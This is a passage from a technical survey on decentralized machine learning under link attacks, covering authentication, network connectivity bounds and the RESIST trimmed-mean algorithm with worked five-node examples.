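An attacker who alters messages on a link can exploit schemes that look for malicious nodes, because these schemes can mistake the altered messages for a node's misbehaviour. In Yuan and Ishii's method, each node broadcasts its own value, the values it received from its neighbours in the previous round, and a list of the neighbours it considers malicious. Its neighbours can then check its arithmetic. For example, a node that holds 10 and has neighbours at 8, 4, 9 and 6 should move to the average, 7.4. The method can work even in some networks where more than half of the nodes are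 malicious, but it assumes that false information comes only from nodes.

Suppose an attacker changes E's message to A to 1000. A honestly reports that it received 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1000 and moved to their average, 202. The arithmetic is correct, but B, C and D all received 5 from E. In Yuan and Ishii's model, E must have sent everyone the same value, so the only remaining explanation is that A falsified its entry, and the others should exclude A, the victim. Pasqualetti and colleagues also explicitly treat a defective link as misbehaviour by the node that receives the message. This correctly describes the effect on the network, but a detector built on it would attribute the fault to an honest node.

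Excluding A moves the training goal for the other four from 3 to 3.5, the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and leaves A with only its own data. The attacker can then alter one message to B, one to C and one to D in later rounds. If exclusion is permanent, four altered messages are enough to leave all five nodes training alone. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) describes a "sandtrap" attack with a similar result, but there Byzantine users isolate a victim so that it and the other honest users don't learn from each other, whereas here the defence isolates the nodes.

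Sometimes excluding an honest participant's data is unavoidable. In *Resilient Distributed Optimization Algorithms for Resource Allocation* (2019), each device has a single channel to a coordinator. If an attacker controls that channel, the coordinator cannot learn the device's costs, so the paper drops them from the objective even though the device is honest. In decentralized learning, exclusion is usually unnecessary. When one of E's links carries false messages, E's data can still reach everyone over the other three.

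Blaming the link instead of either node avoids the mistake. Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues do this in *ODSBR* for messages that travel through several wireless devices. When the two ends of a link disagree, at least one of them is faulty or something has gone wrong between them, and avoiding the link is the right response in each case. Their protocol uses authenticated acknowledgments to find a faulty link after about $\log n$ faults on a path of length $n$. A malicious device can bring suspicion only on its own links, so it cannot frame a link between two other devices. Barak, Goldberg and Xiao (2009) give formal security definitions for locating faulty links in *Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet*. Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues (2007) warn in *A Cryptographic Study of Secure Internet Measurement* that, without such protections, a network operator can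 blame an innocent operator for traffic it lost itself.

The ring attack from the previous section, in which the attacker alters each node's message to the next, shows the benefit of blaming the altered links rather than the nodes. Excluding every sender of a false message would leave no nodes. If the network instead drops the five altered links, each node still has three incoming and three outgoing links. With equal weights of one quarter, plain averaging preserves the mean, and all five nodes converge to exactly 3. The trimmed mean, which doesn't require identifying the source of the false messages, left them near 3.7.

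Permanently dropping links is dangerous when the attacker can move between them. In a network of five fully connected nodes, an attacker that alters one incoming link per node in each round can reach all 20 links in four rounds, and the nodes would have cut every one. Awerbuch and colleagues instead penalize the use of a suspect link and restore it after enough good traffic. Liu and colleagues' filter discards a suspicious message for that round only and checks the same neighbour afresh in the next.

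### What reputation scores would do

Reputation systems exclude nodes from training more gradually, and most assume that the sender is responsible for a bad message. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* has several nodes evaluate contributions against a public benchmark, and no single noisy evaluation decides a node's reputation. This protects an honest node against one altered message. But if an attacker keeps altering the node's contributions on a link to its evaluators, consistent evidence accumulates against the honest node.

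Stricter penalties are easier to exploit. In *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain* (2023), auditors halve a client's reputation if its model's accuracy falls more than two standard deviations below the mean. Clients regain 0.01 per round for each standard deviation above the mean. A client at 0.8 would fall to 0.4 after one altered submission. If it then stayed one standard deviation above the mean, it would need 40 rounds to recover, and a client of average accuracy would never recover. An attacker who could alter an unprotected submission once every few dozen rounds could keep an honest client's reputation low indefinitely.

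*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) measures trust without test data, by how closely each update agrees with a robust average of all updates. Trust rises slowly and falls quickly. This suits node attacks, but under a link attack the sender loses trust for changes made in transit. An honest hospital with unusual data may also lose trust. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) adapts its screening rule to participants with different data. Its experiments use poisoned training data, so the sender is at fault.

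Scoring also produces errors when every fault comes from a node. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), peers' reputations tracked their behaviour well, even when a good peer turned malicious at epoch 100 and a malicious one turned good. Yet once the system had settled, about one in five of the updates it discarded was good.

The harm from a wrong score depends on who uses it. If only A stores a low score for E, and uses it only to give less weight to E's messages, A is in effect treating the link as faulty. B, C and D still give E's messages their normal weight. If A's score goes into a shared ledger, one altered link can get E excluded from the whole network.

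Some scores rely on the signal instead of the value it carries. In *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems* (2022), each robot or vehicle receives a stream of trust observations about every neighbour, which can come, for instance, from comparing the neighbour's reported position with the direction and strength of its radio signal. This could expose a false access point that transmits in E's name from the wrong place, but not a compromised router further along the path, because the final radio signal would still come from the right transmitter.

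### How authentication reverses the claim

Without authentication, an altered link is harder to locate than a compromised node. Both ends of the link are honest, so an audit of either finds nothing, and blaming any node is wrong. The case that altered links are harder to detect at all is much weaker, since a Byzantine node can send one neighbour a false message that is just as hard to detect, or send all of them the same undetectable falsehood.

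Authentication lets A check that a message came from the holder of E's key and that nobody changed it on the way. If an attacker without the key changes E's 5 to 7, or even to a more plausible 5.001, the check fails immediately. A doesn't need a history of past rounds, echoes or assumptions about E's data. A can also tell which link the bad message arrived on, so the attacker gains nothing by switching links. A compromised E could deliberately send messages that fail the check, but A would discard those too.

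Authentication offers little protection against a compromised node, because the attacker holds the node's keys. Gil and colleagues make the general point that "authentication does not equal trustworthiness". Authentication verifies who sent a message, but not the program or data that produced it.

Signatures are a form of authentication that other nodes can also verify, so they help against a node that contradicts itself. If E signs a 5 for B and a 10 for A in the same round, the two messages prove that E is at fault. Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee that their system eventually traces any fault that affects a correct node to a faulty one, and that a correct node can always defend itself against a false accusation. In the dispute between A and B, A would have to produce a 7 signed by B, and without one nobody has grounds to exclude B. But if a compromised E signs the same 10 for everyone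 and trains as if it were true, every signature is valid and every message is consistent, so Sundaram and Gharesifard's attack still works unchanged. Authentication therefore reverses the claim for altered messages, which become the easiest attack to catch, while a careful attack by a compromised node stays hidden.

When a message does not arrive at all, the receiver again cannot tell whether the node or the link is at fault. *PeerReview* treats a node that fails to respond as suspect, and correct nodes stop communicating with it until it acknowledges the outstanding message. An honest node clears itself as soon as its acknowledgment gets through, but an attacker on its links can also block the acknowledgment and keep the node isolated for as long as the blocking lasts.

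## Cryptographic authentication: what it stops and what it leaves

Once nodes authenticate their messages, an attacker on a link can do little more than block them. The tools for this are old and take little computation, and every web browser uses them. Whether a system still needs a learning algorithm that tolerates altered links depends on whether it uses these tools and whether their assumptions hold.

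### One model update from E to A

Suppose E's model has a billion parameters of two bytes each, so its update to A is a 2-gigabyte file. E and A share a secret key, a random string of bits that nobody else has. E runs the key and the file through a message authentication code (MAC), a function that returns a short tag, typically 16 bytes long, and sends the tag with the file. A runs the same function on the file it receives, using its own copy of the key, and accepts the file only if the result matches the tag it received.

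An attacker who changes even one bit of the file needs a new tag, and without the key can only guess among $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) possible tags. A billion guesses per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in 800 billion chance of producing a valid one. Some common schemes give a slightly weaker guarantee for long messages. In AES-GCM, which protects much web traffic, the chance of success per attempt can grow with the number of 16-byte blocks under one tag. For the largest message unit that web traffic uses, the chance is about $2^{-118}$, which is still negligible.

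Authentication adds little data or computing time. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, cuts the file into records of up to 16,384 bytes and adds 22 bytes to each, 16 of which are the tag. That adds about 2.7 megabytes, or 0.13 per cent, to the 2-gigabyte update. A processor core with built-in encryption instructions handles several gigabytes per second, so the work takes less than a second at each end, compared with 16 seconds to send the file over a one-gigabit connection.

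Only A can rely on a tag from E, because A has the same key and could have made the tag itself. With a digital signature, E signs with a private key, and anyone who has E's public key can check the result. Ed25519, a common scheme, produces 64-byte signatures regardless of file size. E needs only one signature for all its neighbours, instead of a separate tag for each, and B can pass the signed update on to A without being able to change it undetected.

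If E and A have never shared a key, they have to create one over a link the attacker controls. In the Diffie–Hellman exchange, both start from two public numbers, here 5 and 23. E picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of $5^6$ on division by 23, which is 8. A picks 15 and sends the remainder of $5^{15}$, which is 19. E then raises 19 to the power 6, A raises 8 to the power 15, and both get the remainder 2 as their key. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, it cannot feasibly work out the secrets from them.

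An attacker who can alter messages picks a secret of its own, 13, and replaces both numbers with 21, the remainder of $5^{13}$. E then computes 18 and A computes 7. The attacker can compute both, so it can read every message, change it and attach a correct tag. Authenticated key exchange prevents this by having E and A sign the numbers they sent and received. The attacker cannot sign 21 in E's name, so A breaks off the connection. The method works only if A already knows E's true public key.

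E has to tag the round number, the sender and the receiver along with the model. Otherwise the replay attack described earlier still works, and if E and A use one key for both directions, the attacker can also send A's own update back to A as if it came from E. TLS prevents both attacks within a connection by numbering its records and using separate keys for each direction. TLS 1.3 has an optional fast start that does not protect the first data sent against replay, so a training system that uses it still has to check round numbers itself.

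### Altered messages become missing ones

A discards any message whose tag fails, so altering a message has the same effect as blocking it. Without tags, an attacker on the link from E to A could set A's plain average to any number, but with them it can only block E's value of 5, which moves A's average to 2.5. An attacker controlling all four of A's incoming links could choose which values A averages with its own 1, but the result would always be between 1 and 3.33.

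The difference grows over time. If the attacker blocks the link from E to A in every round and the nodes only average, all five settle at 55/19 (about 2.89). If the attacker instead writes 1000 into an unauthenticated message in every round, all five drift towards 1000. Nodes that use authentication tags also do not need to trim against link attackers, so A computes exactly 3 when nobody attacks, while the trimmed mean gives 2.67.

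A and E can remove the remaining error if both treat the failed link as down in both directions and count their own models twice. A then computes (1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2.2 and E computes (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 3.8, while the other three compute 3. The mean of the five results is still 3, and all five nodes converge to it if they keep averaging this way. E has to find out that A rejected its message, and because the attacker may block that notice too, A can send it through B.

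### How many separate routes a message needs

The general remedy for bad links is to send a message by several routes, and authentication roughly halves the number of routes needed. The relevant measure is edge-connectivity, the smallest number of connections whose removal splits a network in two. The theorems count a two-way connection as one edge, so one bad edge corresponds to two of the links defined earlier.

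If an attacker can alter messages on up to $k$ connections and the nodes have no signatures, reliable delivery requires an edge-connectivity of at least $2k+1$. Hitron and Parter (2020), in *Broadcast CONGEST Algorithms against Adversarial Edges*, credit Andrzej Pelc with the proof. In such a network, a sender can transmit copies of a message along $2k+1$ routes that share no connection. The attacker can alter at most $k$ copies, so the receiver takes the majority. Albouy, Gelles and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Communication Byzantine Reliable Broadcast under a Message Adversary*, note that the result also follows from Danny Dolev's earlier work on faulty nodes.

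In a ring, a message from E can reach A by only two routes, one in each direction, which is too few without authentication. If one link is compromised, A may receive 5 by one route and 1000 by the other, with no way to tell which is correct. If E signs its message, A can keep the copy with the valid signature, so one intact route is enough. *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026) makes the same observation for networks with faulty relays. When the attacker controls $k$ links, an edge-connectivity of $k+1$ guarantees an intact route, but with an edge-connectivity of only $k$ the attacker can cut every route.

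| Network | Edge-connectivity | Bad connections it survives if they can alter messages | Bad connections it survives if they can only drop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of any size | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Five nodes, fully connected | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Well-connected network with seven neighbours per node | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 100 nodes, fully connected | 99 | 49 | 98 |

Majority voting can fail when the attacker moves between links. If E sends A one copy directly, one through B and one through C, the attacker can alter the direct copy in the first round and B's relayed copy in the second. Two of A's three copies are then false, although the attacker controlled only one link at a time. *Low Congestion Cycle Covers and their Applications (2018)* deals with an attacker who picks a new link each round. Its defence relies on the attacker being able to corrupt at most one of the copies that travel in the same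 round, so it does not protect copies that travel in different rounds.

Nodes don't need to vote on signed messages. If every node forwards the signed update in every round, and the attacker can block at most $k$ connections per round in a network with edge-connectivity above $k$, at least one new node receives the update each round. The update therefore reaches everyone within $M-1$ rounds. *On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2026) proves a similar bound for faulty nodes in networks whose connections change over time. Occasional message loss does not raise the paper's connectivity requirement, as long as each connection on the route keeps reappearing and sometimes delivers messages.

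Relaying three copies of the 2-gigabyte update takes three times the bandwidth, and the routes may be long. Hitron and Parter cite networks of diameter $D$ (the largest distance between two nodes) in which the longest of three separate routes must have a length proportional to $D^3$. Their own algorithm for one bad edge takes roughly $D^2$ rounds, but it is designed for short messages, not models.

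Albouy and colleagues mention an exception to this, from results by Censor-Hillel and colleagues and by Frei and colleagues, for attackers who can rewrite every message on every link but cannot remove any. Any computation is still possible against such attackers if the network stays connected after the loss of any one edge, because nodes can communicate through the fact that a message arrived, whatever it contains. Sending a model this way would be impractically slow, but the result shows that removing messages is a different power from altering them, not just a weaker one.

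### What an attacker on the link can still do

An attacker who chooses which clients' messages to drop can do serious harm, whereas dropping messages at random does little. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski et al., 2022) studies an attacker who wants the shared model to fail on one class of inputs, such as a minority language in a word-prediction model. The attacker joins as an ordinary client to receive the server's model every round, and watches the network to see which other clients take part. Encryption hides each client's update, but the attacker can still infer which clients hold the relevant data. Whenever the model improves on the target class, the attacker raises the score of every client that took part in that round, and over many rounds the clients with the relevant data get the highest scores. With 100 clients and ten per round, it takes about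 46 rounds on average for every client to take part at least once.

The attacker then blocks those clients. In a text-classification task, dropping the updates of five clients that held the target class cut accuracy on that class from 87 to 17 per cent. When some compromised clients also sent poisoned updates, accuracy on the class fell to zero. In an image task with encrypted traffic, an attacker who could see only a third of the clients reduced accuracy on the target by 43 per cent of its original value.

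The server can use the same method as a defence. In the version by Severi and colleagues, it scores clients by how much the model improved when they took part, and chooses the high scorers more often. This raised accuracy on the text task to 96 per cent, above the 87 per cent without an attack. Decentralized learning has no server to choose participants. A node could favour its more useful neighbours, but if the attacker blocks all four of E's outgoing links, A, B, C and D cannot recover E's data by choosing differently.

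Signatures cannot prevent isolation either. Fang and colleagues warn that, without enough connectivity, an attacker on the links could cut some nodes off permanently. Albouy and colleagues give the exact limit for broadcast with signed messages and no bound on delays. Their attacker controls $t$ Byzantine nodes and can also delete up to $d$ copies of each message an honest node sends to all the others. Reliable broadcast among $n$ nodes is possible only if $n > 3t + 2d$, and even then no algorithm can guarantee that more than $n - t - d$ nodes receive the message. With 100 nodes, no Byzantine ones and $d = 10$, the attacker can pick ten nodes and delete every copy addressed to them. In the five-node network, $d = 1$ is enough to isolate A, because the messages to A from B, C, D and E belong to four different broadcasts and the attacker can delete one copy from each.

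Delay matters most when training does not run in fixed rounds. The attacker can hold back E's updates for an hour and then release them in order, each with a valid tag and the expected sequence number. A would then average in an out-of-date model. A can reject updates older than some limit, but a strict limit also excludes slow honest devices.

Authentication does not hide traffic. Feng, Grübl and colleagues (2026), in *UnlinkableDFL*, note that an observer of decentralized learning can still see who communicates, when, and which packets belong together across rounds. This information could help an attacker choose which links to block. Their system splits each model into encrypted fragments of equal size and sends them through other nodes by random routes, with random delays and dummy packets. In their tests, an observer could guess who had sent a fragment no better than chance, but the delays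 and forwarding made up most of the system's overhead. The design assumes an observer who never drops or delays packets. In *FLINT* (2026), a passive listener uses a 5G base station's scheduling information, such as the size of each data block, to infer the architecture of a model whose updates are fully encrypted.

The remaining weak point is the public key. If A accepts the attacker's key as E's, every later check succeeds and the attacker can again alter messages freely. To prevent this on the web, an authority that both sides trust signs a certificate stating that a certain key belongs to a certain name. But authorities can fail. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) warns that an attacker might bribe, compromise or impersonate whoever sets up the keys. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created a certificate for Google's sites, which an attacker used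 to intercept the traffic of users in Iran.

Signatures also depend on the cryptosystem being sound and the attacker's computing power being limited, as Bonomi and colleagues point out. Voting over separate routes works even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

### A compromised node passes every check

An attacker who controls E also has its keys, so it can send A the value 1000 with a correct tag, and A still computes 202. The clearest practical difference between the two attacks is that authentication catches a 1000 inserted in transit but not one sent by a compromised node.

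Besides exposing a Byzantine node's contradictory messages, as described earlier, signatures stop it from altering what it relays for others. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved that exact agreement without signatures requires a second condition in addition to the one-third limit described earlier. The faulty nodes must number less than half the network's connectivity, the number of nodes one must remove to split it. Vaidya and Tseng compare these requirements with the limits for signed messages and for nodes that can only crash. The table applies their limits to five fully connected nodes that must agree on a yes-or-no value.

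| Kind of fault | Limit on faulty nodes, as a share of all nodes | Limit from connectivity $\kappa$ | Faulty nodes that five can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine, no signatures | Less than one third | Less than $\kappa/2$ | 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Less than one half | Less than $\kappa$ | 2 |
| Crash only | Fewer than all | Less than $\kappa$ | 4 |

With signatures, the connectivity limit is the same as for crashes, because a faulty relay can at worst drop a message. The limit on the share of faulty nodes is still stricter than for crashes, because a Byzantine node can sign its own false input. The table assumes that messages arrive within a known time. If delays have no bound, the limit for signed messages returns to a third, and five nodes can again tolerate only one faulty node. Signatures help training even less, because plain averaging accepts any signed value.

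### Are link attacks a solved problem?

Where devices have keys, altered messages need no special learning algorithm. Authentication adds a fraction of a per cent to the traffic and leaves the attacker able only to drop messages, whereas trimming discards honest data in every round and requires a denser network. A designer who also fears Byzantine nodes still needs robust averaging, but can set its limit for the number of bad nodes and rely on authentication to detect altered messages. The arguments for handling altered links in the learning algorithm all concern systems where devices lack keys or do not check messages.

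Authenticated key exchange can build a secure channel over an insecure link, so Fang and colleagues go too far when they reply that key-based defences are unsuitable where secure communication links are lacking. The devices do need to have each other's true public keys beforehand, or an authority they both trust. Hospital staff can install these by hand, but cheap sensors from several manufacturers, or robots that meet for the first time in the field, may have neither.

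A network may have keys for only some pairs of devices. *Reliable communication over partially authenticated networks (1999)* determines when reliable communication is possible in this case by comparing the graph of which devices can reach each other with the graph of which devices share keys. For example, if A and E share no key but each share a key with B, E can send its update through B, with a separate tag on each leg. This protects the update from everyone except B, which can alter it if compromised.

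Some radio systems have no separate messages for a tag to protect. In over-the-air computation, all devices transmit at the same moment on the same frequency, each with a signal strength that represents its value, and the receiver picks up the sum. This saves a great deal of radio time. If five devices send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the receiver gets 15 and divides by five to get an average of 3. An outsider who also transmits 985 raises the sum to 1000 and the average to 200. Nordlund, Chen and Larsson (2023), in *Detecting Active Attacks in Over-the-Air Computation using Dummy Samples*, stress that the receiver cannot pick out outliers, because the signals combine before they reach it. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, agree that analogue transmission makes Byzantine attacks harder to deal with.

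Nordlund and colleagues show that a shared secret helps even here. Each device adds some zeros to its list of values, then applies a random rotation to the whole list. All the devices and the receiver derive this rotation from the secret. The receiver undoes the rotation on the sum, and without an attack the extra positions contain only noise. An outsider does not know the rotation, so its signal spreads evenly over all positions, and the receiver raises an alarm if the extra ones contain too much energy. In simulations with 100 devices that each sent 1,000 values, detection worked well and took little extra radio time. The receiver can tell only that the sum is bad, so it has to discard every device's contribution for that round. A compromised device has the secret, so it can evade detection by adding nothing to the extra positions.

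*Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access (2025)* changes the transmission instead. Each device transmits on a channel resource reserved for the value it holds, so the receiver gets something like a count for each value and can apply a robust average. All of these systems have one central receiver, but a node in a decentralized network that added up its neighbours' signals over the air would have the same problem.

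Data-centre links often lack authentication for the sake of speed. Large training clusters rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer write straight into another's memory without involving the processor or operating system. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) explains that RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication. In its tests over a 40-gigabit network card, RDMA reached 37.2 gigabits per second and ordinary TCP reached 21.6, so the 2-gigabyte update would take 0.43 seconds instead of 0.74. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that the access keys and sequence checks in RDMA over Ethernet do not stop attackers from hijacking existing connections, which earlier researchers found easy.

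Bångsbo and colleagues put the encryption into the network switch, where it reached at most 1.9 gigabits per second. At that rate the update would take more than eight seconds. Their design protects only against eavesdropping. It leaves replay and tampering out of scope and adds no authentication tag, so it would not stop a man in the middle from altering a model. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks (2024)* describes a better option, sRDMA, which adds an authentication tag to each packet's header and does the cryptographic work on the network card. Some expensive cards encrypt RDMA traffic themselves. Leaving these links open is therefore a choice about cost, which is reasonable where a single operator controls the whole building but much less so in a data centre that several customers share.

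### How current systems protect their links

Software for training within one data centre assumes the network is trusted, while software for training across the internet assumes it is not. The security policy of PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning framework, warns that its distributed functions are for internal networks only. For speed, these functions check no permissions and send messages unencrypted. Anyone who extends such a run across several sites has to send the traffic through an encrypted tunnel. If they forget, training works just as well and they get no warning.

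Libraries for internet-wide training authenticate connections by default. Hivemind, on which Prime Intellect built OpenDiLoCo and Gensyn built RL Swarm, sends its traffic through the peer-to-peer library libp2p. Libp2p derives each device's name from its public key, so a device connecting to that name can check the key without a certificate authority. Psyche, the network on which Nous Research began training a 40-billion-parameter model in 2025, uses the library Iroh, which also addresses devices by public key. The research prototype by Feng and colleagues uses QUIC, a transport protocol with TLS built in.

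Federated learning frameworks rely on certificates. NVIDIA FLARE gives each participant its own certificate, which the server and clients use to authenticate each other. In Flower's 2025 releases, the server does not start without certificates unless the operator sets an option named "insecure". This default is sensible, but the option is convenient for a first experiment and easy to leave on afterwards. Severi and colleagues treat encrypted traffic as the typical deployment and unencrypted traffic as a worst case they do not expect in practice. Reliable figures on how often operators run without protection are hard to find.

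Even a correct setup proves only that a message came from the holder of a certain key. Gilbert shows a weakness this leaves in secure aggregation, where clients hide their models behind random masks that cancel out when the server adds everything up. The clients depend on the server to tell them who else is taking part, so a dishonest server can invent the other participants and give each one a valid key. It then knows every mask except the victim's own contribution and can recover the victim's model. Open training networks have a related weakness, because anyone can generate a new key and join. An attacker who cannot alter E's messages to A can connect to A under its own name, and A then has a Byzantine neighbour on a correctly authenticated link.

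## Training despite altered messages: robust averaging

When devices have no keys or do not check them, a node has to train on values that may be false. Even when devices check keys, a compromised neighbour can sign false values. In both cases, the averaging step has to limit the effect of false values. RESIST, an algorithm that Fang and colleagues designed for altered links, does this with repeated trimmed means, and they prove that it converges for three classes of loss function.

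### One block of RESIST

RESIST divides training into blocks of $J$ time slots. In each of the first $J-1$ slots, every node exchanges models with its neighbours and replaces its own model with the trimmed mean. In the last slot, the nodes send nothing, and each takes one gradient step of size $h$ on its own loss.

The table shows one block in the five-node network with $J = 3$, $b = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, while an attacker writes 1000 into every message from E to A. As before, each node's loss is half the squared distance from its starting value.

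| Node | Start | After one trimmed mean | After two | After the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.67 | 2.89 | 2.70 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.90 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.10 |
| E | 5 | 3.33 | 3.11 | 3.30 |

If the blocks continue, A settles at about 2.79 and E at about 3.21 after each gradient step. Two rounds of trimming then bring all five within about 0.01 of the correct answer, 3.

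No message crosses the network in the last slot, so a link attacker cannot touch the gradient step.

A large $J$ uses a lot of bandwidth. With $J = 11$ and a 2-gigabyte model, each of the five nodes receives ten rounds of four models, or 80 gigabytes, for every gradient step. With $J = 2$ it receives 8 gigabytes. Fang and colleagues present the schedule as a saving because a larger $J$ means fewer gradient computations for the same number of messages, which helps when computing is the bottleneck. Projects that train across the internet are usually limited by bandwidth instead, so they take many gradient steps between exchanges.

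RESIST's algorithm and proofs evaluate the gradient at different models. The algorithm as written uses the model that comes out of the trimmed-mean rounds, while the equations behind the theorems use the model that went into them, so strictly the theorems cover a slightly different procedure. In the five-node example, both versions bring the network to the same value if $J$ is large, and the difference between them should be small whenever the models already nearly agree.

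### Why a surviving false value does limited harm

The theorems rely on a lemma that each node's new value after a single trimmed mean equals a weighted average of unaltered values, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

This holds because an altered value that survives trimming lies between two honest values. The attacker altered at most $b$ of the node's incoming messages, including the surviving one, so at most $b-1$ of the $b$ values discarded above it can be altered. At least one of them is therefore honest, and the same is true of the $b$ values discarded below it.

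If the attacker replaces E's message to A with 3.001, A discards B's 2 and D's 4, keeps C's 3 and the forged value, and computes (1 + 3 + 3.001) / 3, or about 2.33.

The lemma allows some freedom in choosing the honest weights here, and the choice affects how quickly the nodes can be proved to agree. Fang and colleagues write each surviving value partly in terms of the honest values discarded above and below it, which gives A a weight of 1/3, C 1/6, and B and D about 1/4 each. The average is still 2.33, and none of the weights is tiny. Treating 3.001 as almost entirely C's 3 with a trace of D's 4 would give D a weight of only 1/3000. An attacker could make that weight as small as it liked, and a proof that needs information to flow from D to A would fail. In general, Fang and colleagues' construction gives every node at least $n - 2b + 1$ weights no smaller than a constant $\beta$, where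 $n$ is its number of neighbours.

The lemma applies to each parameter separately, so an attacker can still cause a node to compute a model that is not a weighted average of the honest models. Suppose each model has two parameters, and the two are equal in every honest model: A holds (1, 1), B holds (2, 2), and so on. The attacker replaces E's message to A with (1000, −1000). For the first parameter, A discards 1000 and 2 and gets 2.67. For the second, it discards −1000 and 4 and gets 2. Each result is an average of honest values, but (2.67, 2) has unequal parameters, which no weighted average of the honest models could have. In a neural network, whose parameters work together, such a mixture could perform worse than any of the models that went into it.

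### Where the exact average goes

Plain averaging with balanced weights preserves the mean of the nodes' models, but trimming does not, because it gives some nodes' values more total weight than others'. The table shows the total weight that the five nodes give to each starting value in one round. In the ring attack, the attacker writes 1000 into the message from each node to the next.

| Starting value | Plain average | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, ring attack |
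|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B: 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| C: 3 | 1 | 5/3 | 1 |
| D: 4 | 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| E: 5 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Mean after the round | 3 | 3 | 3.47 |

Without an attack, the two extreme nodes lose most of their influence, and the mean stays at 3 only because the starting values are symmetric around 3. Under the ring attack, A's influence stays at 1/3 while E's rises to 4/3, so the mean increases. Nobody can correct this afterwards, because a sender does not know how much weight its receivers gave it.

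If trimming continues for many rounds, the nodes converge to a weighted average of their starting values, which is about 3.69 under the ring attack. Gradient steps do not remove this error. After a long run of trimmed means, all five nodes hold some common value $v$. The gradient step moves each one a tenth of the way back to its own data, to $0.9v + 0.1x_j$, where $x_j$ is its starting value. These five numbers have the same order and relative spacing as the original five, so the next run of trimming turns them into $0.9v + 0.1 \times 3.69$. Repeating this process brings the common value to 3.69, and a smaller step size would only slow the convergence.

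### What the theorems guarantee

In each of RESIST's guarantees, the error shrinks at a known rate until it reaches a floor, whose height depends mainly on how much the nodes' data differ. One part of the floor, which the paper calls $C_0$, measures how much, at the network's current model, the slope of the true average loss differs from the slope of the loss with the uneven weights that trimming and the attack produce. In the ring example the two slopes are $w - 3$ and $w - 3.69$, so $C_0$ is 0.69.

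| Loss | Step size | What gets small | Speed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Fixed | Distance from the best model | By a constant factor per gradient step | Terms in $C_0$ and $h$ |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Fixed | Loss above its minimum | By a constant factor per gradient step | Terms in $C_0$ and $h$ |
| General smooth | Shrinking | Smallest squared gradient so far | Slightly slower than $1/\sqrt{S}$ after $S$ gradient steps | A term in $C_0$ |
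| General smooth | Fixed at $1/\sqrt{S}$ | Average squared gradient | $1/\sqrt{S}$ | A term in $C_0$ |

A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola with curvature $\mu$. For such losses, the distance between the network's weighted average model and the best one is, in the long run, at most $C_0/\mu$ plus a term proportional to $h$. The example has $\mu = 1$, so the first term of this bound is 0.69, which equals the actual error.

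The paper's general estimate of the floor is much looser. It bounds the sum of $C_0$ and $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ adds up the distances from the common best model to each node's own best model. Here $\Delta$ is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the sum is about 6.7. The estimate uses only the largest difference between any two nodes' gradients, which is 4, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the number of nodes and parameters. For five nodes and one parameter, it gives 52. With a million parameters, the factor would be in the millions.

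For strongly convex losses, the error floor disappears if all the nodes have the same loss function, so an attacker within the limit cannot stop the network from reaching the right answer. But each node could then reach that answer without exchanging any messages. Collaboration is useful when the nodes' data differ, and in that case the guarantee is only approximate.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz result covers some losses that are not bowl-shaped, and it needs the condition only for the average loss, not for each node's. It bounds the loss instead of the distance to a minimum, because such a loss may have many equally good minima. For general smooth losses, which include those of many neural networks, the theorems show only that the gradient becomes small. The gradient is also small near a saddle point, where the loss could still fall in some direction, and Fang and colleagues leave escaping saddle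 points to future work.

All the results assume that the models stay within some bounded region throughout training. The assumption holds in the five-node example. Trimming keeps every value between the smallest and largest honest ones, and a gradient step with $h = 0.1$ moves a node towards its own data, so no node leaves the range from 1 to 5. This argument fails for a neural network, because a gradient step can move a model outside the range of the others. Fang and colleagues say that the lemma does not settle whether the models stay bounded, and they offer only a restricted example in which they do. Forcing each model back into a fixed region would keep the models bounded, but the theorems do not cover that version of the algorithm.

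### What the nodes learn about unseen data

A model that fits the training data well may still do badly on new data, and the error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. With $M$ nodes and $N$ samples at each, a node training alone would have an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. A network that used all the data equally would have one proportional to $1/\sqrt{MN}$. RESIST falls somewhere between, at

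$$\frac{\|\alpha\|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \frac{1}{M} \le \|\alpha\|^2 \le 1$$

where $\alpha$ lists the weights that the nodes' data end up with. One can read $1/\|\alpha\|^2$ as the effective number of nodes. If three of the five nodes had equal weight and the other two had none, it would be 3.

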